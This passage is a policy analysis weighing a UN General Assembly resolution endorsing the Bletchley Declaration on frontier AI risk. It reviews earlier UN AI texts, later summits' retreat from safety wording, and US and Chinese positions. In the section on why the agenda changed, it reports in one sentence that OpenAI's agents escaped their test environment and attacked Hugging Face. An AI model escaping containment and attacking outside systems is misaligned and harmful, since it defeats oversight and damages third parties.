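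This record complicates the case for the Declaration. The Assembly welcomed a text that China had refused to join, and China voted for the resolution. The Assembly could therefore also welcome the Hiroshima texts by a large majority, perhaps even with China's vote, although China helped negotiate the Hague Code and had no part in Hiroshima. Still, China's endorsement of the Declaration no longer looks necessary for passing a resolution, and matters more for what the resolution would be worth afterwards.

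The three precedents also suggest that where a text comes from matters more to absent members than whether the great powers support it. The debris guidelines and the cyber report came out of the United Nations, and the Assembly adopted both without a vote. The Hague Code came from outside and has repeatedly gone to a vote. Three cases are weak evidence, and there is at least one exception. Governments and industry built the Kimberley Process, a certification scheme against trade in conflict diamonds, outside the United Nations, and the Assembly backed it without a vote in 2003. However, the Assembly had called for such a scheme in 2000.

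The Declaration would probably do better than the Hague Code. Missiles are central to the security of Iran, Pakistan, India and Egypt, and subscribers to the Code have to report their launches. Very few countries have a frontier AI company to protect, and the Declaration requires little even of those that do. A vote still seems likely, with a large majority in favour and a group of countries abstaining because they object to the process.

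### What the Assembly has already said about AI

A resolution would be worthwhile only if it added something to the Assembly's existing texts. By the end of August 2025, the Assembly had adopted four texts on civilian AI, all without a vote.

| Text | Origin | Main subject | What it contains on risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Resolution 78/265, March 2024 | United States | Safe, secure and trustworthy AI for sustainable development | Accidents, threats from malicious actors, discrimination, and harm to privacy and human rights |
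| Resolution 78/311, July 2024 | China | Help for developing countries in building AI capacity | Very little; mostly access and fair conditions for business |
| Global Digital Compact, September 2024 | Negotiations among all members | Digital cooperation in general | A "risk-based" approach and "robust human oversight" |
| Resolution 79/325, August 2025 | Negotiations among all members | The rules for a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI | New bodies to assess and discuss risks, but no list of dangers |

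None of the four resolutions mentions catastrophic harm from AI or the loss of human control over it. The closest passage is in resolution 78/265, where the Assembly warned that badly designed or malicious AI could increase the risk of accidents. Those could include catastrophic accidents, but the rest of the passage is about inequality, bias and human rights, and few readers would think of developers losing control of an AI system.

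The Assembly adopted the Pact for the Future, with the Compact as an annex. In the Pact, world leaders wrote that they faced "rising catastrophic and existential risks", but they did not say that AI was one of them. A defender of the Declaration could fairly describe a new resolution as joining two ideas already in texts the Assembly has adopted.

The Assembly has arguably gone further than the Declaration on testing. In resolution 78/265, it encouraged governments to promote ways of testing AI systems and reducing their risks before deployment, while the Declaration calls for testing without specifying when. The Declaration's special responsibility for developers would still be a useful addition, because it applies specifically to the small number of companies working on the most powerful systems, whereas the 2024 resolutions apply to AI in general.

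Resolution 79/325 slightly weakens the case for endorsement in one respect, because its panel of 40 scientists could describe the risk of catastrophe without Bletchley and with better evidence. The scientists serve as individuals and produce an annual report that does not recommend policies. However, a report from them would not mean that 193 governments accept that the risk exists. Resolution 79/325 also strengthens the case, because members want the panel to study many other things, and a resolution on frontier AI would give it a clear reason to spend time on that subject. The global dialogue has a similarly broad agenda, which includes safe AI alongside capacity gaps, human rights, open-source models and several other topics.

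The Assembly limited its 2024 resolutions and the mandate of its panel to AI outside the military domain. The Bletchley Declaration has no such limit. If delegations copied the Assembly's usual limit into a frontier resolution, military powers would find it easier to accept, but the resolution would not cover a dangerous model built for an army.

The 2024 texts also make Bletchley somewhat less remarkable as a moment of agreement between Washington and Beijing. China co-sponsored the American resolution and the United States supported the Chinese one, so in 2024, at least, the two could agree on AI texts in the full Assembly. But they had agreed on the warning about catastrophe only at Bletchley.

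### The countries that were not there

In 2024, the United Nations advisory body examined seven international AI initiatives, including the Declaration. The seven members of the G7 were in all of them, and 118 countries were in none. About 46 of the 164 members that have not agreed to the Declaration in their own name had therefore joined at least one of the other six.

A delegate from one of the 118 could object without disputing anything the Declaration says about frontier risk. Twenty-eight governments and the EU chose the subject, settled the wording and set no programme of work for problems such as access to AI. If the Assembly approves the Declaration, the next group of governments will have a good reason to negotiate a text before consulting everyone else. Cuba's delegate made essentially this argument about the Hague Code.

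Supporters can answer that the group at Bletchley was unusually mixed and included some governments that had resented such groups in the past. Of the fifteen countries that abstained on the Hague Code in the full Assembly in 2004, Brazil, India, Indonesia and the United Arab Emirates agreed to the Declaration in 2023. These four would find it hard to complain about a group they had joined. But this does little to answer objections from Mexico, Pakistan, Malaysia or Bangladesh, which also abstained in 2004 and have still not joined the Declaration. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda agreed to it, but they had no mandate to speak for the other 51 African members.

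Small groups write the first drafts of many resolutions. The United States, for example, drafted 78/265 and then gathered many co-sponsors. Most delegations do not seem to mind if someone else writes the draft, provided that they can ask for changes. An annexed Declaration would not meet that condition. If the sponsors allowed amendments, they could no longer promise to deliver the 2023 wording, and if they refused, they would be repeating Chile's mistake.

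A more practical answer is to leave the Declaration's weak passages on development as they are and rely on resolutions that cover the subject better. The preamble could recall resolution 78/311, which China wrote and more than 140 countries co-sponsored, and present frontier risk as a separate problem that also deserves attention. This might satisfy governments whose main complaint is that the Declaration neglects development, but it would not satisfy those that want something in return for their support, such as money or computing power. Some of them may prefer the 2026 New Delhi summit text, which has much broader backing.

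People in the 118 countries also have an interest in the warning itself, because an engineered pandemic or a large cyberattack would harm them wherever it started. A statement by all 193 governments would let a country without an AI industry say that the risk concerns it too. This seems to be the best reason for an absent government to vote yes, but it is an equally good reason to support a new statement on frontier risk instead of the Bletchley text.

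A resolution that restates the Declaration looks like the most promising form. It gives the member states that were absent from Bletchley a real part in the drafting, and it omits only the sentences that are out of date or about the original group. The sponsors could not then say that the world had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration itself. But they could still get a handful of its sentences into a United Nations text, including the one on catastrophic harm, if the United States and China were willing to agree to them again.

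## How later summits moved away from frontier risk

The governments that agreed to the Bletchley sentences in 2023 have mostly not repeated them since, which makes it harder to persuade the United Nations to endorse them. After Seoul, the summits covered more subjects and attracted far more governments, and their texts dealt less and less with frontier AI. This is a problem for the argument's fifth premise, that these governments still hold to the Declaration.

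### The wording from Seoul to New Delhi

The summits moved away from frontier risk after Seoul. Ministers at Seoul wrote more about frontier models than governments had at Bletchley, and they hoped to have proposals for severe-risk thresholds ready before the next summit.

France and India co-chaired that summit in Paris in February 2025. The summit statement (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025) contains no thresholds and no mention of frontier AI. The signatories "commend" the Bletchley and Seoul summits for their role in international cooperation on AI safety and "note" the resulting voluntary commitments, but they do not reaffirm the Declaration. They use the word "risks" only once, when they promise to keep addressing "the risks of AI to information integrity". Their priorities were wider access to AI, trustworthy systems, innovation, jobs, sustainability and international cooperation.

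The New Delhi summit of February 2026 moved even further away from frontier risk. India organized it around seven "chakras", or pillars, which included skills, energy efficiency and the use of AI in science. The New Delhi Declaration (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026) does not contain the words "frontier", "risk" or "safety". The table gives word counts for the body of each text. The Seoul counts come from the Ministerial Statement, because most of the Bletchley countries agreed to it.

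| Word | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "frontier" | 8 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| "risk" or "risks" | 18 | 22 | 1 | 0 |
| "safety" | 12 | 21 | 4 | 0 |
| "safe" | 3 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| "catastrophic" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "access" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| "voluntary" | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 |

A keyword table in *India AI Impact Summit 2026*, on Sunil Abraham's website, also gives zero for frontier models, risk and safety in New Delhi. Its figures for Bletchley are several times higher than the counts given here, presumably because it covers more documents than the Declaration. The table has at least one mistake: it gives zero for words beginning with "open" in New Delhi, where the governments mentioned "open-source" applications. Its zeros for frontier models, risk and safety are correct.

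In New Delhi, governments came closest to discussing frontier risk in a section on "Secure and Trusted AI". At Bletchley, governments had affirmed that "deepening our understanding of these potential risks", and of how to address them, was "especially urgent". In New Delhi they noted that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". The resemblance could be a coincidence, but if the drafters adapted the Bletchley sentence, they replaced "risks" with "security aspects" and "especially urgent" with "important". Dawn's *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’* (2026) reported criticism that the New Delhi text was too generic to protect the public.

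The drafters had settled on this wording before the summit began. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) is a revised draft that the Council's secretariat circulated to EU delegations on 10 February, and it is nearly identical to the final text. EU governments, six of which had individually agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, therefore had more than a week to ask for a sentence on frontier risk, but the final text doesn't include one.

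### Who supports each text

While the wording on risk was disappearing, the list of supporters was growing.

| Text | Supporters | Original Bletchley countries missing | African countries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU (29 countries since October 2024) | None | 3 |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Brazil, China, Ireland | 3 |
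| Paris statement, 2025 | About 60 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | Israel, Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, United Kingdom, United States | 7 |
| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency | Nigeria, Türkiye | 12 |

Sources disagree about how many countries signed in Paris. The Canadian list has 58, and Business Standard (2025) gave the same number, but Climate Action's *Leaders from Government, Business and International Organisations make Commitment to Sustainable AI* (2025) counted 61. Of the six absent Bletchley countries, the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign. Nobody seems to have reported a refusal by the other four, so one or more of them could be among the extra three.

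The New Delhi total also rose, from the 86 countries Dawn reported the day after India released the text to the 89 reported a few days later in Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026). Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined after the summit ended.

Neither of the two Bletchley countries missing from the New Delhi list appears to have objected to the text. Nigeria had signed in Paris and, according to Abraham's website, co-chaired one of India's seven working groups with Switzerland, so opposition to the agenda probably does not explain its absence. Türkiye is missing from both the Paris and New Delhi lists, although it agreed to the stricter Seoul statement. A government that accepted severe-risk thresholds is unlikely to object to skills training, so the explanation is more likely to be administrative.

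The New Delhi list also includes rivals such as Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and the United States and China. Most of its lead over the Bletchley Declaration comes from countries outside the EU, whereas EU members account for much of the lead of Japan's Friends Group. Excluding EU members, 63 countries have endorsed the New Delhi text and 23 have agreed to the Declaration.

### Why the agenda changed

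The summit series has no permanent staff to carry a subject over from one year to the next. Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) describe informal governance, "host-driven agendas" and an ad hoc secretariat in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, an update to their proposals for reforming the series. A host that isn't very interested in frontier risk can choose another subject, and the names of the meetings reflect this. Britain held an AI Safety Summit, France held an AI Action Summit, and India then opted for "impact", as the Atlantic Council (2025) noted.

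Transformer's *India's AI summit is trying to do too much* (2026) blames President Macron for abandoning the focus on safety at the Paris summit. On the New Delhi summit, it quotes Abhishek Singh, a lead organizer who runs the Indian government's AI programme. He gave three goals: using AI to empower people and promote innovation, "projecting India as the service provider for AI for the whole world", and widening access to computing power, data and algorithms. He insisted that the safety of frontier models would "remain on the table", but thought that "the conversations have moved on from Bletchley Park" because "over the last two years, the worst has not come true".

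Singh was right about the record, but it is a poor reason to drop the subject. The Bletchley governments were worried about models that did not exist yet, and two years without a catastrophe are little evidence about those models. Five months after his summit, OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, though even that was not a catastrophe. In The Irish Times' *Tech leaders outline AI dangers and opportunities at Dublin summit* (2026), Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis called the recent incidents "early warning shots" and said they had not been major because the systems "aren't that powerful yet".

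The developing countries had a more substantial complaint, which was that they had barely featured at the earlier summits. Transformer writes that most of them are understandably more worried about getting access to AI than about catastrophic risks. Some safety researchers accept part of the blame. Niki Iliadis of The Future Society, a nonprofit, told Transformer that the field had not done well at bringing the global South into the conversation, and called this "a flaw". India became the first developing country to host a summit in the series, and the agenda in New Delhi was much closer to these countries' priorities.

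This explains why governments took up access and skills, but it doesn't fully explain why they dropped risk. Governments in Seoul had covered safety, innovation and inclusion in one text. The New Delhi declaration also left out the present-day harms that many participants at Bletchley had wanted addressed alongside the frontier ones. It does not mention bias, privacy or human rights, all of which are in the Bletchley text. Someone who thought in 2023 that fear of catastrophe was drawing attention away from ordinary harms would have expected those harms to get more attention once the fear had gone.

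Commercial interests probably help explain the shift, since a government that sells AI or wants to attract AI companies has an obvious reason to keep the word "catastrophic" out of a summit's closing text. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) describes both Paris and New Delhi as a move from governance and safety "toward innovation and the projection of national AI champions". It also reports that the organizers in New Delhi kept civil society groups out of the main discussions on the day the technology executives attended. According to Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), American officials used the summit to promote exports of chips, cloud services and models.

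Rivalry between governments made it harder to agree on anything specific. During the summit India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on semiconductor supply chains. Fortune's *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes the alliance as an effort to counter China's AI industry. At the same time, India was asking China to endorse its declaration, which China did. Isabella Wilkinson, a researcher at Chatham House, told TIME that fragmented geopolitics, intense competition and the drive for more profitable AI were not "particularly conducive to global cooperation".

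These causes are hard to separate because India wanted both customers and a voice for developing countries. The host's choice probably mattered most, though. Other governments had to approve the text, but India decided what it was about, and the others had little reason to fight over an omission.

### What the companies promised in New Delhi

In New Delhi, the word "frontier" still appeared in a separate set of voluntary promises by companies, which the Indian government called the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon, Cohere and four Indian developers, but no Chinese companies.

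According to IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South*, the companies made two commitments. They agreed to use anonymized and aggregated data on how people use their systems to help governments study the effects on jobs, skills and productivity, and to strengthen the evaluation of AI systems across languages and cultural contexts. The first commitment was a success for Singh, who had been hoping for the usage data and had told Transformer shortly before the summit that getting companies to agree was a "work in progress".

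Neither commitment is about severe risk, unlike the ones companies signed in Seoul. In New Delhi, "frontier" mostly described which companies had signed. Better evaluation in more languages could still help with safety. For example, testers could check whether a model that refuses a dangerous request in English also refuses it in Hindi or Swahili, but the companies did not promise to do this.

The summit's organizers had also told Transformer to expect a "global governance framework for AI" from the working group on safe and trusted AI, which Brazil and Japan co-chaired with India. The declaration instead includes a voluntary collection of tools and benchmarks from that part of the programme, called the Trusted AI Commons, with a voluntary guidance note. It contains nothing called a global governance framework.

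### What Switzerland plans for Geneva

The next summit will take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. Switzerland has set two priorities for it: AI as a source of prosperity for all and the "trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI", according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026). The word "safe" has returned, but it applies only to the use of AI. Albert Rösti, the Swiss minister responsible, said that the summit would build on New Delhi and advance the discussions from Bletchley, Seoul and Paris. Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* gives the motto as "Bridging Innovation and Trust".

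Rösti wants a joint declaration, which governments would develop further at the 2028 summit in the United Arab Emirates. Whether it will cover frontier risk is unclear, and his own views give little reason to expect it. In Blick's *Albert Rösti pocht weiter auf minimale KI-Regulierungen* (2026), he argues for minimal regulation and wants companies to set most of the standards. He welcomed the recent decisions by American companies to slow down as a sign that they could manage risk on their own.

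In a November 2026 *Parldigi direkt* column for Inside IT, the Swiss Green parliamentarian Gerhard Andrey calls for an international basis for handling extreme risks from AI, like those for nuclear energy, systemically important banks, and chemical and biological hazards. He also wants independent testing, because developers still largely check their own models. Andrey says that members of every parliamentary group back a motion along these lines, and that the government, after some initial hesitation, has asked parliament to accept it. His account may be a little optimistic, since the motion is his own. Still, the motion is the best sign so far that frontier risk could return to the summits.

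Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, as did every earlier host in the summit series. Either country could quote it in a new text without asking its officials to accept anything new.

### Whether the governments have dropped the subject

Of the 28 countries that agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, 26 endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which leaves out the potentially catastrophic harm they had warned of at Bletchley. They had also resolved to "intensify and sustain" their cooperation on frontier risk, partly through "future international AI Safety Summits". The summits continued under other names and mostly dealt with other subjects. Ministers in Seoul had hoped for proposals on thresholds, but neither the Paris nor the New Delhi text contains them. The Paris text acknowledges Bletchley politely, while the New Delhi text does not mention it.

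The thresholds are the most damaging item on that list because they had something like a deadline. The Paris signatories neither published proposals nor explained why they needed more time, though governments that cared about the subject could have done either, even if the proposals were weak. The general silence is weaker evidence because governments often don't mention old agreements in new ones.

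Those who think the Declaration still stands can point out that no government appears to have withdrawn from it, and that New Zealand joined five months after Seoul. The signatories in Paris commended the Bletchley summit, and the governments in New Delhi said they were working "in complementarity with existing international and other initiatives". Governments can also adopt a text about development without abandoning an earlier one about danger. China's resolution on AI capacity, which the General Assembly adopted in July 2024, contained very little about risk, and nobody took this to mean that the Assembly had abandoned the American resolution from March.

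Some Bletchley governments have also continued to work on frontier risk outside the main summits. Nearly all of them nominated experts for the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report. Canada, France and the Netherlands joined the new Paris Declaration on AI safety and security in November 2026, although France had supposedly given up on the subject at its own summit in February 2025. The Irish Times reported that in October 2026, after the summer's incidents, European Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen told an audience in Dublin that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control".

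The United Nations has also taken up the theme. *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026), a UN News story reprinted by Global Issues, describes the central question of July's Global Dialogue on AI Governance as whether AI could benefit everyone without causing catastrophic harm. This is a journalist's description, not something governments agreed to, but it would have been an unusual description of the New Delhi summit.

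The Declaration remains the only text from the summit series in which the United States and China both acknowledged that AI could cause catastrophic harm. China did not join the Seoul statement, and the United States did not sign in Paris. Both endorsed the New Delhi text, but it does not mention risk.

On balance, the record suggests that governments neglected the warning about frontier risk rather than rejected it. A government that rejected it would probably have said so somewhere, or at least stopped sending experts to study it. Neglect is a smaller obstacle to a United Nations resolution than open rejection, because governments could vote yes without reversing themselves. But sponsoring a resolution takes months of negotiation and many favours. A group of governments that couldn't get one sentence on frontier risk into the New Delhi text, and may not have tried, seems unlikely to make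 that effort soon. The relic theory is therefore more persuasive as an account of the governments' priorities than of their beliefs.

### Whether the New Delhi text is the better candidate

The New Delhi Declaration is a stronger starting point than the Bletchley Declaration for winning the votes of as many governments as possible. Cuba, India, Iran and Mexico, all critics of the Hague Code on missiles, have endorsed it. So has the current American government, which refused to sign in Paris. Still, 103 United Nations members, including Nigeria, Pakistan and South Africa, have not endorsed it, compared with 164 for the Bletchley Declaration.

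The difference in support, however, mostly reflects how many governments each host invited, so it does not show that dozens of governments would reject the Bletchley warning. Britain kept its summit small, and almost every government that attended agreed to the text. Nobody asked Russia, Iran or most of Africa in 2023 whether they accepted that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. India's summit had representatives of more than 100 countries, according to *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism*, and 90 endorsed its text.

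China's endorsement of the New Delhi text may also reflect less involvement than its endorsement of the Declaration. One participant quoted in *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* reported hardly any Chinese participation in New Delhi. This may be partly because the summit coincided with the Lunar New Year, as Alanoca and Okolo note.

The Assembly would lose nearly everything that makes the Declaration worth endorsing. The New Delhi text has no warning about misuse or loss of control, no special responsibility for frontier developers and no call for safety testing. After an attack like the one on Hugging Face, a diplomat could quote little more than its statement that governments "recognize the importance of security in AI systems". DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what’s next for AI governance?* (2026), a commentary on the summit, points out that the text sets out principles without any mechanism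 for holding anyone to them. The Declaration has no such mechanism either, but it does describe the risks.

The New Delhi text gives only weak support even to its own programme. The governments "take note of" six of its initiatives, including a charter on spreading access to AI and a set of principles on retraining workers. The Assembly treats that phrase as neutral, so by adopting the text, 193 governments would take no position on most of the things it lists. The Assembly's 2024 resolutions already go further on testing and on capacity in developing countries. If the Assembly endorsed the New Delhi text as its statement on AI, it would add very little on development and weaken its position on safety.

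Some experts would object to looking for a universal text. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) proposed splitting the series into two tracks, in which a core group of leading AI countries and companies would work on advanced AI and a much broader group would work on how AI can serve the public. Lucia Velasco told Transformer that it "wouldn't make sense" to discuss signs of rogue behaviour in the latest model with every country. That seems right for confidential test results, but it doesn't apply to a short statement that the danger exists. Such a statement contains no secrets, and countries without AI companies can affirm it just as easily.

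Sponsors could also combine the two texts in one resolution, taking the passages on access, skills and infrastructure from New Delhi and the paragraph on frontier risk from Bletchley. Governments that want the United Nations to discuss development would get language that 90 countries have already endorsed. The United States and China would each be asked to support sentences they have accepted before, though the United States did so under two different presidents. India would find it difficult to oppose either part.

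The draft's provisions on development could displace its paragraph on frontier risk. Before the New Delhi summit, Nicolas Miailhe, who co-founded the dialogue group AI Safety Connect, worried that seven themes would dilute what governments had started at Bletchley, and he suggested pushing "one thing, maybe two". In a negotiation among 193 governments, far more delegations would want to strengthen the passages on access than would insist on the word "catastrophic". The sponsors would have to decide in advance to withdraw the draft if it lost the paragraph on frontier risk, because the Assembly already has texts covering most of the rest.

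## Whether the United States would still support the text

The Biden administration agreed to the Bletchley Declaration in 2023. The Trump administration does not appear to have withdrawn from it or reaffirmed it since taking office in January 2025. If the same wording were put to the UN General Assembly as a resolution, the administration would have to decide whether to approve it in a forum it distrusts.

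### What the Biden administration supported

Vice-President Kamala Harris represented the United States at Bletchley. Two days before the summit, President Biden had signed an executive order that went further than the Declaration by requiring developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results. During the summit, the administration announced an American AI safety institute.

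Harris did not fully share the hosts' priorities, though. In a speech at the US embassy in London that day, she warned of cyberattacks and bioweapons made with AI. She then argued that when an old man loses his health insurance because of a faulty algorithm, that is existential for him.

Biden also took the subject up directly with Xi Jinping, and in November 2023 they agreed that government experts should meet to address the risks of advanced AI, according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson* (2024). The experts met in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls that meeting a mismatch, because Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials, so the talks drifted into politics and trade. The White House's list of Chinese participants includes the science and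 industry ministries, so the mismatch may have been only partial. Apart from the leaders' agreement on nuclear weapons later in 2024, little cooperation followed until this year, according to Malay Mail (2026).

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office. In June 2025 his Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center still evaluates models for dangerous capabilities in fields such as cybersecurity and biology, so the administration has continued some of the safety work despite dropping the word "safety".

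### Why the two countries refused to sign in Paris

The United States does not seem to have published formal reasons for rejecting the Paris summit statement in February 2025. The best guide to its reasons is Vice-President JD Vance's speech at the summit. Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, "which was the title of the conference a couple of years ago". He argued that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and warned other governments against partnering with authoritarian regimes on technology.

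Vance's remark about the earlier conference is probably the closest a senior member of the administration has come to disowning Bletchley. He dismissed the summit's theme but did not dispute anything in the Declaration. Still, his complaint about safety makes it hard to argue that Washington refused to sign the Paris text only because of its language on inclusion and sustainability.

Britain's reasons were almost the opposite. A government spokesperson said that the statement did not offer "enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not adequately address the harder questions about national security. A text on misuse and loss of control would address at least part of that complaint. Britain's refusal to sign is therefore not evidence that it would oppose the Declaration from the summit it hosted, even though it and the United States declined to sign the same statement on the same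 day.

### What the administration has done since

In September 2025 the administration sent the United Nations two rather different messages. Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the ban on biological weapons using an AI verification system, and that he hoped the United Nations could "play a constructive role". The next day his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI".

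American votes have followed Kratsios's version more closely. A month before his speech, the Assembly created its scientific panel on AI without a vote, and the United States did not force one. In February 2026, the Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the panel's 40 members, the Associated Press reported, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American representative, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel, which cannot regulate anyone, an overreach of the United Nations' mandate.

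Bengio confirmed to TIME that the United States had also declined to back the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, which is not a United Nations project. American officials had given feedback on earlier drafts, and it isn't clear whether they disliked the contents or wanted fewer international commitments.

Later in February, the United States endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. Kratsios repeated in his speech at the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. He evidently saw no contradiction, and there may be none, because the declaration is entirely voluntary and contains nothing about risk.

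| Date | Text or decision | Forum | American response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Summit | Agreed, under Biden |
| March 2024 | Resolution 78/265 on trustworthy AI | General Assembly | Sponsored it, under Biden |
| May 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement | Summit | Agreed, under Biden |
| February 2025 | Paris statement | Summit | Refused to sign |
| August 2025 | Creation of the scientific panel | General Assembly | Let it pass without a vote |
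| February 2026 | International AI Safety Report | Expert group backed by governments | Declined to back it |
| February 2026 | Appointment of the panel's members | General Assembly | Voted against |
| February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | Summit | Endorsed |
| September 2026 | Dialogue and incident channel with China | Bilateral | Agreed |

### The dialogue with China

The last row of the table would have looked unlikely in early 2025. In May 2026, after Trump visited Beijing, the Chinese government confirmed that it would hold a formal dialogue on AI with the United States. South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) described a shared worry about terrorists and criminal gangs misusing the technology. The first danger in the Declaration's paragraph on frontier risk is similar.

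*Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (Zhang, 2026) reports that American and Chinese teams discussed AI again in September, during trade consultations. Xi then came to Washington, and on 25 September the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". The two governments would exchange views on risks and benefits, meet again by November, and set up a channel for communicating about incidents.

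China confirmed all of this the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical except that the Chinese one uses the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and mentions AI incidents. The White House had claimed that the leaders agreed to use the term "super intelligence". The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that Trump wants the term in all American documents because "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. The disagreement over the term is a bit silly, but it would come up whenever an American delegation negotiated a resolution on frontier AI.

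Trump did not present the dialogue as a reason for caution. Before the summit he wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. Xi, however, called for AI to remain under human control. Afterwards, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He also said he would rather not share much with China while America was ahead.

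On 29 September, Trump and the heads of the six American companies signed the White House accord. The Associated Press and other news organizations reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". It suggests that the administration can accept that developers are responsible for safety, as long as the companies mostly police themselves.

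#### The meeting in Shenzhen

The next exchange with China was due by November, when Trump was to meet Xi at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent previewed it in a speech on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as expecting the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models "before their release". He went further than the Declaration on the timing of tests.

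Xi and Trump met on 19 November. In the Chinese account, relayed by Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. Global Times presents this as Xi's view, not as a joint agreement.

Bessent told CNBC the next day that the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, as reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Trump announced something broader at a press conference the same day. He joked that super intelligence might be "too super", then said that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did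 not say what these would be or when anyone would negotiate them.

No joint text on AI had followed by late November. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included the military understanding, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither side had explained how it would work. It is also unclear whether officials held a separate session of the Dialogue in Shenzhen or whether the leaders' hour together counted as the promised exchange. The leaders have another chance in December, when The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* expects them to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami.

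In September Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, but in November he was promising some. KJZZ connects the November announcement with a series of technology outages in the United States, after which he replaced the White House's cyber director. But at the APEC summit he had also declared that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, according to VOA. His statements could support almost any prediction of how he would instruct the US delegation in New York.

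### Would Washington accept the words because they bind nobody?

The United States would plausibly still support the Declaration. It would not slow any company down, and this administration has accepted voluntary texts before, including the New Delhi Declaration and its own accord with the companies.

The United States has also warned of dangers close to the Declaration's special concerns. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, warns that the most powerful systems may soon pose new national security risks, including cyberattacks and help with biological and other weapons. The plan says less about loss of control, although it supports research into making AI systems easier to understand and control. Bessent has since partly addressed loss of control by speaking of keeping human judgment in command.

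The Declaration's opening paragraphs would be harder for the United States to support. They praise the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, which an American representative told the Assembly in March 2025 that his government "rejects and denounces". They also mention climate, inclusion, fairness and bias, and the paragraph on frontier risk mentions disinformation. Under the Action Plan, a federal agency is to remove references to climate change, misinformation, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its guidance on AI risk. If sponsors annexed the whole Declaration, the United States could vote against it because of these passages alone, whatever its view of the warning about catastrophic harm.

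A short resolution on frontier risk alone would avoid most of these objections. But developing countries would probably ask to restore the Sustainable Development Goals, since the Assembly refers to them constantly. The sponsors would then have to choose between American support and support from some of the countries they most need.

The main weakness in this case is that the United States has opposed the Paris statement and the International AI Safety Report, which were also non-binding. Voluntary wording looks necessary for this administration's support, but it has not been enough.

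### Would it reject them because of the forum?

The evidence here is stronger. Kratsios objected to international bodies governing AI, Lovelace objected to the United Nations doing so, and Trump objected to "globalist" regulation in general. Their government's behaviour mostly fits these objections. Within about two weeks in February 2026, it voted in New York against a list of scientists and endorsed a declaration by 90 countries in New Delhi.

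The Paris statement and the International AI Safety Report are exceptions to this pattern, since both came from outside the United Nations and the United States supported neither. The administration may have two separate objections, one to governing AI through the United Nations and the other to texts that dwell on safety. If so, a resolution based on Bletchley would face both objections, whereas the New Delhi text faced neither.

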